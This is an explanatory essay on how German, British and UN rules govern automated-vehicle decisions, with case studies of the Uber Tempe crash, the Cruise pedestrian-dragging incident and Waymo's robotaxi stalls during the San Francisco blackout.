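Suryana and colleagues used the interviews to identify 13 categories of reasons that should influence a car's manoeuvres. The experts consistently put safety first, but thought that how strictly a car should follow traffic law depended on the situation. They weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against each other. The researchers' framework, based on these answers, ranks safety at the top and leaves room for judgement below it. It lets the car break traffic law within limits when there is a good reason, whereas German law requires the car to stop if continuing would break a traffic rule.

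The interviews show which reasons experts think should count, but they don't give the numbers a planner needs. "Safety first" could mean a strict ranking, where the car stays behind the cyclist whenever overtaking adds any risk. It could also mean a threshold, where someone has to decide how much extra risk to the cyclist is acceptable to get the passenger to the meeting on time.

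## German law on unavoidable crashes, and the British alternative

Under German law, the software of a driverless car stuck behind an obstacle may not decide by itself to break a traffic rule, however much time that would save, but a person can approve the manoeuvre remotely. For unavoidable crashes, German law rules out certain reasons for choosing between people but does not prescribe the choice. The British test is whether the car drives as safely as a careful and competent human driver.

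### The Ethics Commission's rules

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission of 14 experts to draw up ethical guidelines for automated driving. They included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the president of the German Automobile Club. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired the commission. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules.

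The Commission wanted engineers to prevent dilemmas, for example by limiting where cars operate and making them drive defensively. If harm is still unavoidable, the car must put human life before animals and property. The Commission knew this rule could go wrong, since damage to a road tanker could cause an oil spill that injures people. It kept the rule because engineers could implement it and it seemed likely to prevent the most accidents in most cases.

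The Commission took a different view of choices between one human life and another. It said these "depend on the actual specific situation", including unpredictable behaviour by the people involved, so nobody can clearly standardise them or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. It argued that, under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court judges culpability afterwards, when it knows the circumstances, whereas a programmer has to write a general instruction beforehand. The Commission therefore wanted an independent public agency to study crashes systematically and pass on the lessons.

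The Commission also worried about who makes the choice. In its example, a driver on a hillside road comes upon children playing and must either drive off the cliff or risk killing them. If software controls the car, a programmer has already made that choice for the driver, and the Commission objected to this even where the programmer's answer is ethically correct. It held that nobody should have to sacrifice their own life for others, but also that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who take no part in creating them. These two principles conflict in the hillside example if the children count as uninvolved, and the Commission did not say what the car should do.

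Another rule requires the car to enter a "safe condition" without human help in an emergency. The Commission left later lawmakers to define that condition and hoped that countries would agree on one definition.

### Excluding reasons without choosing an outcome

The Commission's ninth rule forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable crash. Suppose a car cannot stop in time, with an old man ahead of it and a young woman in the next lane. The rule does not specify which of them the car should hit. A tester could check compliance by swapping the two people in a simulator and leaving everything else the same. If the swap changes the car's path, the car is making a forbidden distinction. It passes if it brakes in its lane both times, or if it takes the path with more room to slow down both times, so two cars that comply with the rule could hit different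 people.

Planners that estimate injuries are harder to check because the estimate may depend on each person's mass, as it does in the Munich planner. If the software guessed a pedestrian's mass from their build, the car could take a different path for a heavy man than for a slight one, and build is arguably part of physical constitution. Engineers could avoid this by assuming the same mass for every pedestrian.

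The ban rests on the constitutional principle that all people have equal worth. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) points out in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* that a law that lets algorithms make life-and-death decisions could look like official approval of the idea that some lives are worth more than others.

The ninth rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, so the car may not sacrifice one person to save several. Here the Commission followed a 2006 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court on the Aviation Security Act, which would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. Yet under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The Commission reconciled the two by comparing such programming to vaccination. It reasoned that, before anyone knows who will be in a crash, software that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's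 interest, including that of the few people it later harms.

That condition is hard to meet. Software that always steers towards the smaller group might reduce total deaths, but someone who usually cycles alone would bear more of the remaining risk than someone who rides in a group. The Commission could not agree on whether a car should save as many people as possible when several are already in imminent danger, and it recommended further study.

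### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

Germany's parliament turned some of these rules into law in 2021. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), the law's explanatory memorandum links the accident-avoidance requirements to the Commission's findings. The current text is in the Road Traffic Act, which the Bundesministerium der Justiz (justice ministry) publishes as *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*. Section 1e lists what a driverless car must be able to do in the area where the authorities have approved it to operate.

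The car needs an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account, with human life first. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weight those lives by personal characteristics.

Section 1e is narrower than the Commission's code. It does not ban offsetting victims against one another or give uninvolved people special protection, and its ban on weighting personal characteristics does not cover the number of people in a group. The section alone therefore does not settle whether a car may steer towards one person to spare three, although the constitutional judgment may still rule that out. The ban on weighting also applies only once danger to life is unavoidable, so a car may slow down early because it has recognised a child.

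Section 1e is stricter about traffic rules. If the car could continue only by breaking one, it must enter a minimal risk condition. The Act defines this as stopping in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on, to give the occupants and everyone else the greatest possible safety. The car must do the same when it reaches its technical limits or the edge of its operating area, when it loses its radio link, or when an occupant deactivates it.

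The car then contacts its Technical Supervision, an individual person who can deactivate the car and approve manoeuvres. The German federal government explains in *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice* that the supervisor does not steer the car remotely.

### The parked van under German law

Suppose the delivery van from the earlier example blocks a German street, with a solid line beside it. The car can get past only by crossing the line, so it stops and switches on its hazard lights. It proposes a path around the van and sends the supervisor data about the scene. If the data allow her to judge the situation and crossing would not endanger traffic safety, the Act obliges her to approve the manoeuvre, and the car drives the path itself.

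The engineers therefore do not need to decide how to weigh two minutes of delay against crossing a solid line. They program the car to stop and ask, and a person decides on each exception. Before the car moves, she applies the standard of whether the manoeuvre endangers traffic safety.

The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre of her own, such as driving partly on the pavement, but the car must check it and refuse if it would endanger anyone. The car therefore stays stationary unless the supervisor approves a manoeuvre and the car's check finds that it would endanger no one. German law thus gives priority to the more cautious decision, whereas the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen had no clear order of priority to follow.

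This arrangement works only when there is time to ask, and waiting can be dangerous. If a fallen tree blocks the lane just after a blind bend and the only way round is across a solid line, the car has to wait for approval while other drivers come round the bend behind it.

Supervision also requires staff. In its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom asks lawmakers to let a company act as Technical Supervision, with clearly assigned roles for its employees, so that fleets can grow more easily. At present the authorities can obtain the supervisor's name and proof of qualifications. If several employees shared the role, an investigator would need good records to find out which one had approved the crossing.

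### The careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that ministers must judge this with the help of a Statement of Safety Principles. The Act requires them to write the Statement so that authorised cars will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads will be safer with these cars than without them.

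The Department published a draft in June 2026 with ten principles. The first, that cars should obey traffic law and the Highway Code (the official guide to road use), is close to a rule. Others are standards. Cars should respond to hazards in a "contextually appropriate" way, behave predictably, and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. The Department uses "predictable" to mean that other road users understand the car's behaviour and that its signals are clear. None of the principles covers how a car should choose between people in an unavoidable crash. The closest is the sixth, under which a car should seek to minimise the potential for harm and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group.

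The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered two other benchmarks: a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The first resembles Mobileye's aim of never being to blame for a crash. The Department argues that a careful and competent driver is better than average, because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. But participants in workshops it commissioned often found the phrase ambiguous.

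Officials are making it more precise. To assess automated vehicles, Britain's driving-test and vehicle-certification agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch approval authority's model for automated lane-keeping systems is a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

The Department decided against a numerical target, such as requiring a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It cites a Waymo study based on 56.7 million driverless miles, but Britain has no comparable fleet, and officials need to decide whether to authorise a car before it has built up a crash record. Self-driving taxis began carrying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, but with licensed safety drivers, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

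The Statement is not yet in force. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the Act is expected to be fully implemented in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Department is analysing the responses, and Parliament must then approve the final text, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. techUK, a technology industry group, supports the standard but wants more guidance on what it means. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne object that the draft only requires cars to "seek to minimise" risk, and argue that cars should have to take active steps to minimise it.

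### The United Nations regulation and unforeseen situations

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The British government expects it to come into force in early 2027. The regulation's benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", is nearly the same as the British Act's.

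The regulation deals with unforeseen situations mainly through the manufacturer's general duties. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also have an audited safety management system, and must monitor and report on its cars in use. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The regulation also contains fallback requirements, which the forum revised before adoption.

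A manufacturer is unlikely to have tested how its car responds when a lorry sheds a load of footballs on a motorway, but it would need to give good reasons in its safety case to believe that the car can cope with unusual objects in fast traffic. If the car still stopped dead among the footballs, monitoring should reveal the failure so that engineers could correct it across the fleet. How well this protects people depends on how critically the authorities examine the manufacturer's arguments.

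The car is not allowed to solve the problem by retraining itself on the road. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the new framework rules out reliance on systems that modify themselves in real time. In 2017, the German Commission would have allowed a car to learn while driving if this improved safety and the car still met the safety requirements. The newer restriction helps regulators and investigators because they can identify and rerun the version of the software that was running when the car encountered the footballs.

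### Notice and hindsight

The main advantage of the German approach is that manufacturers and regulators know in advance what the car must do. An engineer knows that it must stop rather than cross a solid line to pass a parked van, and a regulator can check this on a test track with one van. The company cannot make its cars pass more vans by quietly changing a weight in the software. Manufacturers also know before any crash that they may not program a car to weight people by age. Other road users benefit less, because few of them will have read section 1e.

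A rule gives this notice even where it leads to a bad result, as with the tree after the bend. A standard can adapt better. The British standard of a careful and competent driver covers footballs spilling from a lorry without a specific provision for it. Such a driver would probably ease off, keep a steady course and avoid stopping abruptly in front of fast traffic. German law's general duty to avoid and reduce harm allows some of the same flexibility, but a car that reaches its technical limits still has to stop.

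Under the British approach, a manufacturer may learn what the standard required in a particular emergency only after someone is hurt. Authorisation reduces this uncertainty, because officials assess the car's behaviour before it goes into service. The Department for Transport adds that officials could use the same principles after a collision to judge the car's behaviour and decide on sanctions. Other manufacturers would then learn more about the standard from each published decision.

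Compensation claims may do little to clarify the standard of careful and competent driving. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer pays if an insured car caused the accident while driving itself, and the injured person does not have to prove negligence. A court could therefore award damages without deciding whether the car met the standard, and the regulator would do much of the work of clarifying it.

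Blocked lanes are common and easy to recognise, so a rule seems better suited to them, particularly when a person can approve exceptions. Choices between lives are rare and differ too much for a detailed rule. Lawmakers can give people some protection by excluding a few unacceptable reasons for such choices in advance, without having to foresee each case.

### What investigators can obtain

| Regime | What the car must record | Who can obtain it |
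|---|---|---|
| Germany | 13 listed kinds of data, including position, speed, acceleration, software version, approved manoeuvres and commands sent to the car | Federal and operating-area authorities, and people with legal claims from a crash |
| Britain | Not yet settled | The Act gives the government powers to require data, while insurers' access is unsettled |
| United Nations regulation | Data from an on-board recording system | Manufacturers must monitor and report on performance |

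The German list is in section 1g of the Road Traffic Act. The car's registered keeper must store the data when the supervisor intervenes, when there is a crash or near miss, when the car unexpectedly changes lane or swerves, and when its operation is disrupted. The federal vehicle authority may share non-personal data with universities for accident research, which partly provides for the systematic learning that the Ethics Commission wanted.

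Suppose the car hits an oncoming cyclist while crossing the solid line with approval. An investigator could use the listed data to establish the car's speed and position, which software it was running and when the supervisor approved the manoeuvre. But the list does not mention camera images, the objects the software detected or the paths the planner rejected. It covers information sent to the car but not the data the car sent to the supervisor, so the investigator might know when she approved the crossing but not whether the cyclist was on her screen. A near miss that the car did not detect might not trigger any recording. The ministry can issue more detailed technical requirements, and manufacturers may choose to store more data.

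The United Nations regulation also requires cars to carry data recorders, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. Britain's draft principles do not cover data recording or explainability, which the Department plans to cover elsewhere. The 2024 Act provides for independent investigations, but access to crash data awaits a further consultation, as Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports. Insurers need such data even to tell whether the software or a person was driving.

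Applying a standard also takes more evidence than applying a rule. Position and speed are almost enough to show whether a car stopped before a solid line. To judge whether it drove carefully and competently, an investigator has to reconstruct what a good driver could have seen and done, which usually requires the car's sensor recordings as well. The British government's power to demand data will help only if the car has stored those recordings.

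## Two emergency responses fixed in advance, at Uber and at Cruise

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a woman, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Investigators had detailed recordings of both crashes. Each time, the software misread what was in front of the car and then followed an emergency response that engineers had written in advance.

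### Six seconds in Tempe

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the Uber crash from the car's data. The car was a Volvo with an experimental automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. At about 10 p.m., the car was travelling at nearly 45 mph when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

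| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
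| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. The woman's successive positions would have shown that she was walking across the road, but the software kept discarding them.

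Classifying her correctly might not have been enough, because the software was not designed to consider that pedestrians might intend to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only after tracking someone consistently as a pedestrian. Yet Uber knew that people crossed like this, and used motorised dummies to train its operators for it.

### Uber's one-second wait

With 1.5 seconds left, the planner produced a path around the woman. Three tenths of a second later that path was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³.

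The software then began what Uber called action suppression, withholding braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. If the danger remained after that second, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed, provided this could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

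Oddly, the rule meant that the car would brake to its limit only if the danger had eased during the one-second wait, for example because a pedestrian had stepped back. An emergency was by definition a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve, and waiting would usually make it worse.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the wait because false alarms could make the car brake hard when there was no hazard. It had some reason to worry, since other vehicles had run into the back of its self-driving test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the crash. The NTSB does not give the causes of those collisions.

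False alarms are a reason to check a detection before braking, but a weaker reason to withhold hard braking if the software still predicts a collision after the check. Davnall argues for braking in lane because a slower impact is less deadly, even if the car cannot stop in time, and under Uber's rule the car lost that benefit in the situations where it mattered most.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of the effect of this. When the software registered the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 m from the woman. The estimates below assume that the brakes respond without delay.

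| Response from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph |
| Brakes at once, within Uber's limits | about 35 mph |
| Brakes at once, with the same maximum but building up four times as fast | about 23 mph |
| Brakes at once with all the grip available, about 9 m/s² | stops just short |

On these figures, removing just the one-second wait would have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph. The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered more. On Rosén and Sander's figures, an impact at 23 mph is less than half as likely to kill a pedestrian as one at 39 mph. Judging by the last row, the crash was unavoidable only within limits Uber had set. Real brakes take a moment to respond, though, so even a car braking as hard as its tyres allowed would probably still have hit her, at low speed.

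### What the rule assumed about the operator

Uber's main safeguard was the operator, who was supposed to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. The software did not warn her when the one-second wait began, and its alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react. The one-second wait could work only if the operator had already seen the hazard.

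The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards where she had put it. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It found that she had a clear line of sight and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

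But the NTSB also described such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the ADS driving. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, which was evidence that some were not watching the road. Yet in autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras that faced them.

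Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the ADS was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but it would have been a safeguard that didn't depend on the operator.

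The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre could be reasonable in an experimental system. It objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking hard when that would only soften an impact, because the car had so few other safeguards. Uber later removed the delay, let braking force increase four times as fast, and let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. It also changed the software to keep an object's previous positions after reclassifying it.

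Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the wait, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where the software has more time to check an object before it has to brake hard. The result suggests the wait was unnecessary at those speeds, but does not show how many false alarms there would have been without it at 45 mph.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise's cars had no one behind the wheel, so their software also had to control what the car did after a collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a collision detection subsystem determined whether the car stayed put or pulled over out of traffic, depending on who else was involved, how severe the collision seemed, and where the impact was, such as the front or side.

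On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieced together the timeline from two reports Cruise had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman is the safety engineer who had worked with colleagues to find the gap in Mobileye's following-distance formula.

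| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the woman will cross the car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The software stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
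| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car stood still for a twentieth of a second before it moved again, so remote staff had no chance to intervene. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped with a wheel on her leg. She survived with severe injuries.

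### A learned prediction before the impact

The fixed response caused the dragging, but the car's behaviour before the impact depended partly on a learned model. While the woman was crossing the car's lane, the model predicted that she would leave it before the car arrived. The car therefore sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in front of it. She did leave the lane in time, as predicted, but the car was travelling faster when she came back into it.

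Koopman argues that the car may have broken California law by accelerating towards her. The law requires drivers to take due care and slow down or do whatever else is needed to protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A rule to slow down for anyone in a crosswalk would have left the car further back and moving more slowly when the Nissan hit her, so in this part of the crash a fixed rule would probably have done better than the learned prediction.

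The software also predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. Exponent found that braking as soon as she entered the Cruise car's lane would have avoided her completely. The software sent the braking command about half a second later, after the car had travelled more than 4 m.

### A false input and no step for doubt

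The software registered a side impact because its estimate of the woman's position was wrong. She was close to the front of the car, where the bodywork hid much of her from the lidar. If the software had correctly registered a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Cruise's rule therefore already included a suitable response, but the software selected the wrong one because of the position error.

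Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, so that the car doesn't block traffic while it waits for help. Local officials and residents had often criticised Cruise for blocking lanes, and Koopman suggests in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that the company may have programmed the immediate pullover in response. The car made a second error by trying to pull over when it was already in the outermost lane, which, according to Cruise, its map did not show.

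The rule had no step for cases in which the software might be wrong about the collision. The car pulled over despite information elsewhere in the software that gave reason to doubt its reading of the collision. The car had braked for an object in the road ahead, which its designers had programmed it to presume might be a person. Two seconds earlier it had lost reliable track of a pedestrian a few feet away. After the impact, a side camera showed her legs, which the software briefly detected but did not classify.

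How certain should the software be before it moves? Suppose that q is the probability that someone is trapped under the car, H is the harm of moving if so, and c is the cost of waiting for a person to check. Moving is better only if:

$$qH < c \qquad\text{or}\qquad q < \frac{c}{H}$$

If dragging someone is 100,000 times worse than blocking a lane for a minute, the car should move only when the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 100,000. Engineers would struggle to show that a collision classifier is that reliable, because they have few real collisions with pedestrians to test it on. The software can also misclassify a collision with high confidence, and its estimate of that chance would then be far too low. A better test might use simple warning signs that don't depend on the classification, such as a pedestrian disappearing from tracking just before an impact.

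Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who may be underneath. He thinks a short wait for remote staff is justified even if it holds up traffic. In San Francisco, remote staff connected within five seconds, and one later recalled seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. If the car had waited ten seconds, it could have had an answer from someone who knew it had hit a person.

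Such a wait depends on enough staff being free to respond, and they can also misjudge a collision. Cruise's incident team first classed this one as minor because of how remote staff had described it. Staying put can also be dangerous, such as on a railway crossing, so the rule would need exceptions.

Uber's rule included a step for checking whether a hazard was real, but the car covered most of the remaining distance to the woman during that check. At 43 mph, a car travels 19 m in one second of checking, whereas the same delay does almost no harm if the car is stationary. A designer therefore has to decide what the car does during the check as well as whether to check at all. Uber's car could have started braking and released the brakes if the hazard proved false, while Cruise's only had to stay where it was.

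Cruise's car stopped because a wheel was spinning against the woman's leg and the software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault in the car. According to Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the pullover could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The software had not recognised that anyone was trapped, but a general rule against driving with a possible fault still limited the harm.

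An engineer who knew that the software had registered a side impact could have predicted the pullover, but anyone on the street would probably have expected a car that had just run someone over and stopped to stay there. When emergency crews arrived, they used the car's communication link to ask remote staff to keep it in place while they freed the woman.

### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Cruise employees argued that nobody could reasonably have expected these events. In the messages Luu quotes, one complained that California's regulators seemed to want the car to predict that another vehicle would hit and run. Colleagues called such questions "insane hypotheticals". The company's chief executive described the crash as an extremely rare "edge case".

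Few engineers would write a test for this exact sequence, in which a human driver hits a pedestrian and throws her across a lane boundary in front of a robotaxi. Exponent thought that a human driver could not have reacted quickly enough once she landed there. Some drivers might have slowed earlier, when they saw the Nissan hit her, but that is harder to establish.

The argument is much weaker for what happened after the impact. Designers needed to foresee only that someone might be under the car after a collision, not how they might end up there. Exponent itself wrote that an "alert and attentive human driver" would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Luu's notes record that when Cruise met NHTSA the next day, someone said the last thing anyone would want to do was move with a pedestrian underneath. Attendees disagree about who said it, but none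 of them seems to have disputed the point.

Events that are rare for one driver also become likely for a fleet. Cruise estimated that its collision detection subsystem could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would need at least a thousand years to drive that far. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 10 million miles in 15 weeks and 100 million in less than three years.

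### What the audits found and what regulators heard

The Cruise audit went well as a technical investigation. Engineers identified the faulty subsystem, searched past driving data and ran simulations to estimate how often the problem could recur. A month after the crash, Cruise recalled 950 units of the software. It said the updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October, but did not explain in the recall filing whether engineers had added a check for uncertain collisions or only corrected how the software recognised this kind of collision.

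But regulators depended on Cruise to tell them that the car had moved. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. According to Cruise's summary of the Quinn Emanuel report, the company planned to play officials a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, connection problems probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly, and no one from Cruise mentioned the dragging. City transport, police and fire officials saw the dragging clearly and asked about it.

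Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon but left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the agency. Fortune (2024) reports that early on, Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Journalists saw a video that ended at the impact. After the meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, a Cruise employee wrote that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask".

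Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise misled the public, and at some point did so intentionally, because it knew its first statement was incomplete and decided not to correct it. These conclusions are compatible because Quinn Emanuel was assessing Cruise's briefings to officials, while Smith was assessing what Cruise told the press.

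Cruise's silence about the dragging affected safety as well as trust. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until a fix was ready, and its leaders refused. Driverless cars with the same fault stayed on the road for another three weeks. A regulator that knew about the dragging could have questioned that decision much sooner.

Outsiders also have less evidence about the Cruise crash than about the Uber crash. Smith points out that Exponent's published report is so heavily redacted that readers cannot tell how many cameras the car had. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light. After the Tempe crash, however, an independent board received Uber's data, checked the car's movements against recordings from Volvo's equipment, and published the software's changing classifications.

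### What became of the two programmes

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona later suspended Uber's permission to test there. The company resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two operators in each car. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another driverless-car developer.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere two days later. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

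## The San Francisco blackout and robotaxis at emergency scenes

If Cruise's car had waited for advice from remote staff after its collision, it might not have dragged the woman beneath it. But waiting works only if staff are free to respond, and on 20 December 2025 hundreds of Waymo's cars in San Francisco requested advice during the same few hours.

### Dark signals and unanswered questions

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune reports, and traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Under a fixed rule, Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and drivers take turns crossing.

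Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes a second safeguard, in which a car at a dark signal may ask remote staff to confirm that it is making the safest choice. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike", which created a backlog and left cars standing in the road waiting for answers.

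At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the cars had coped well early in the blackout but that the requests built up towards evening. Waymo had relied on the electricity company's estimates of when power would return, which were too optimistic. It kept the service running so that passengers could finish their trips, then suspended it that evening and brought the cars back to its depots in waves.

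The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the blacked-out area between noon and 11 p.m. and that Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages there. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

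### Why a safeguard for one car can fail for a fleet

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. The figures are illustrative and do not come from Waymo. Suppose 20 remote staff are free to answer questions about dark signals, each answer takes one minute, and a car drives for 20 minutes on average between questions. The staff release 20 cars a minute, and each of those cars drives for 20 minutes before it stops to ask again. No more than 400 cars can therefore be moving at once, however many are in the area. If N is the number of cars, C the number of answers per minute and T the driving time between questions, the number standing still in an overloaded system settles at about:

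$$S = N - C\,T$$

| Cars in the area | Cars standing still | Time each car stands per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none, most of the time | 1 minute |
| 200 | about 10 | 1 minute |
| 800 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 1,600 | 1,200 | 60 minutes |

A company that tried this safeguard with 200 cars would find no problem, but with 800 cars, half the fleet would be stuck. The stopped cars can make the congestion worse, because other cars may need to send requests about them too. If each car sends a request every 10 minutes instead of every 20, 600 of the 800 cars stand still for half an hour each.

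Twenty people can normally support a large fleet because cars run into difficulties at different times, but in a blackout every car has the same difficulty at once. Human drivers also hesitate at dark junctions, but they don't all need instructions from the same office before they go. Mobileye's argument for three separate perception subsystems similarly depends on them rarely failing together.

The known figures suggest that a staff shortage may not fully explain the backlog. Even if every stoppage happened at a dark signal not already counted, the cars met about 8,600 dark signals in 11 hours, or 13 a minute. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars in all its cities. If staffing was similar in December and each answer took one minute, 13 people could have handled a question at every signal. The backlog must therefore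 have come from a sharp peak in requests, from questions that took much longer, from staff being busy elsewhere, or from the way the requests reached them.

Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspects that poor handling of the queue of requests contributed. He had noticed that companies in the industry generally lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff needed to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

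Problems with the phone network may also have contributed to the delays. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* quotes a Waymo spokesperson who attributed some of them to the outage's effect on "local connectivity". Waymo's fuller account, published a day later, mentions only the backlog.

### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo can now tell its whole fleet that a regional outage is under way. Jain explained at the hearing that a car with this information doesn't need to contact remote staff at a dark signal. In the calculation above, halving the number of questions would let the same 20 people just about keep up with 800 cars. Waymo also said it had given its emergency hotline staff more training and set up a way to deal with the most urgent problems first.

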